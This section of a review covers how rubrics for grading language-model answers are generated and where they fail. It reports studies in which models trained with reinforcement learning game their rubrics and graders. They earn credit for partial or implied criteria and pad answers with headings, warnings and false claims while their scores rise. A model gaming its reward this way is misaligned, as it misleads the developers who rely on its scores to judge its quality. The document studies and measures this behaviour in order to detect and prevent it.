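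*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates rubrics from existing preference pairs. A language model receives a prompt, two answers and the label, then writes criteria that explain why one answer is better. The same model then judges the pair using those criteria, and the researchers discard the rubric if its choice contradicts the label. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the remaining rubrics averaged 70.1% across a group of tests, compared with 61.7% for the best earlier model of similar size.

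This filter checks the rubric against the label, which may be wrong. If a labeller preferred a polished answer with a mistake in it, criteria that reward polish will pass. A criterion that penalises the mistake would favour the other answer, so the filter may remove the most useful criterion.

Rubricon, released in October 2026, needs no preference labels. It starts with five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, then has a language model draft five rubrics. For each criterion, it calculates

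edge = share of strong model's answers that pass − share of weak model's answers that pass

If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak ones pass a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge and looks for gaps in it. For example, one request produces a deliberately poor answer whose flaws the rubric might miss, another lists those flaws, and a third turns them into new criteria. Rubricon then removes criteria that have an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could meet.

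Tkachenko and colleagues used rubrics to rank eight models' answers to each prompt, then compared each ranking with the one from experts' rubrics. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they have no relation. Rubricon averaged 0.428 on four benchmarks, 9% higher than the best alternative's 0.393. Even at 0.428, many answers are ranked differently than they are with the experts' rubrics.

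Training Qwen3.5-9B on Rubricon's rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 0.739, compared with 0.708 for the best alternative's rubrics, a relative improvement of 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the grader, the scores dropped to 0.571 and 0.536, but Rubricon's was still higher. Both sets of rubrics were generated automatically, so these results don't show how training on Rubricon's rubrics compares with training on physicians' rubrics.

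Rubricon comes from Handshake AI, which recruits experts to produce training data and sells it to AI developers. The paper recommends that experts always review the generated rubrics. It predicts that this will save an enormous amount of time compared with writing them from scratch, but doesn't estimate how many hours. The advice is sensible, but it also benefits Handshake AI's business.

In *Rubric Armor*, also from October 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues look harder for answers that exploit the rubric. They give the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, and so gives full marks to an answer that places Paris in Asia. Their method, RubricArmor, has a model write such answers on purpose and a separate judge confirm that the defect is serious. It then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and repeats the process for up to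 seven rounds.

With these rubrics, a grader chose the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics from a single request. Accuracy was only 71.7% when a model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The benefit can be small when a stronger model writes the rubrics. On JudgeBench, accuracy with GLM-5.1 rose only from 85.4% to 86.3%. RubricArmor also can't repair a gap that its own judge fails to detect, such as a false claim about a drug that every model involved treats as true.

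### Errors that no criterion covers

Physicians' rubrics have gaps too. In the peanut example, an answer that met all the positive criteria would still score 1 if it recommended ten times the correct dose of adrenaline. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested for this kind of failure on HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 and had another model, which had not seen the rubric, insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. The same grader then scored both versions.

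The inserted errors often left the score unchanged. Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion checked the relevant fact directly, and worst when the error was an addition nobody had anticipated. Twelve clinical reviewers, five of them doctors, examined 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

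In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed AI-written rubrics. Among the pairs with the hardest errors to detect, the share with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Criteria about relevance or completeness mostly couldn't separate a correct answer from a convincing false one.

Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but someone has to think of each type first. Looking up an answer's claims in outside sources caught some errors that the rubrics had missed. Both remedies also flagged some of the original answers, so a developer would have to check whether these were false alarms or real mistakes by o3.

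### How training exploits a rubric

A model in training can learn to exploit gaps in a rubric and mistakes by the grader, as it can with a flawed reward model. A change in the training score isn't enough to tell whether this is happening. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, the average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Exploitation would normally raise that score while real quality fell, so the decline may just reflect unstable training.

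It is also unclear how much their model improved. On 81 separate prompts, its score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best point in training, but the researchers had used the same prompts to choose that point. With new answers and a different grader, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant.

Detecting exploitation takes a better grader that plays no part in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated

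exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's apparent progress was false according to the panel. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria, and GPT-4o-mini on 76–83%.

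The grader gave undeserved points through three kinds of mistake, which were about equally common. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. PRBench requires each criterion to test only one thing, which should prevent many of the partial-credit mistakes but makes rubrics longer.

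Replacing the AI grader with non-experts probably wouldn't help. On 367 professional criteria, Tkachenko and colleagues found that non-experts agreed with experts 64% of the time (kappa 0.28), while GPT-5 mini agreed with experts 72.5% of the time (kappa 0.46). *RAR^2* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to drop criteria when there is evidence that the grader judges them unreliably, though a grader that makes the same mistake every time could still look reliable.

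A better grader also can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric in view, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

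About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. The model could therefore earn points by adding facts, warnings and headings, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. AI wrote the training rubrics, but physicians' criteria have a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of HealthBench's weight rewarding inclusion. The model's HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original answers when judging without a rubric.

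No physicians judged these answers, and the panel's models could all miss the same errors. But AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is hard to dismiss. Adding prohibitions to a rubric isn't a complete solution either. Rubricon removed several from its peanut rubric, including one against saying that the friend could safely stay at home, because an answer that said almost nothing would also pass. Giving the bad advice a negative weight avoids that problem, because an empty answer then earns nothing.

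*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives the grader known biases, so that researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent exploitation by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the answers every 20 steps but was not used in training.

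In the medical run without dropout, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, climbed to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Dropout, which ignored half the criteria, raised Sonnet's average score over the last 200 steps from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Both averages are still below the peaks without dropout, so a developer would have done better to stop training when Sonnet's score began to fall. Sonnet cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but it only had to grade a sample of answers every 20 steps.
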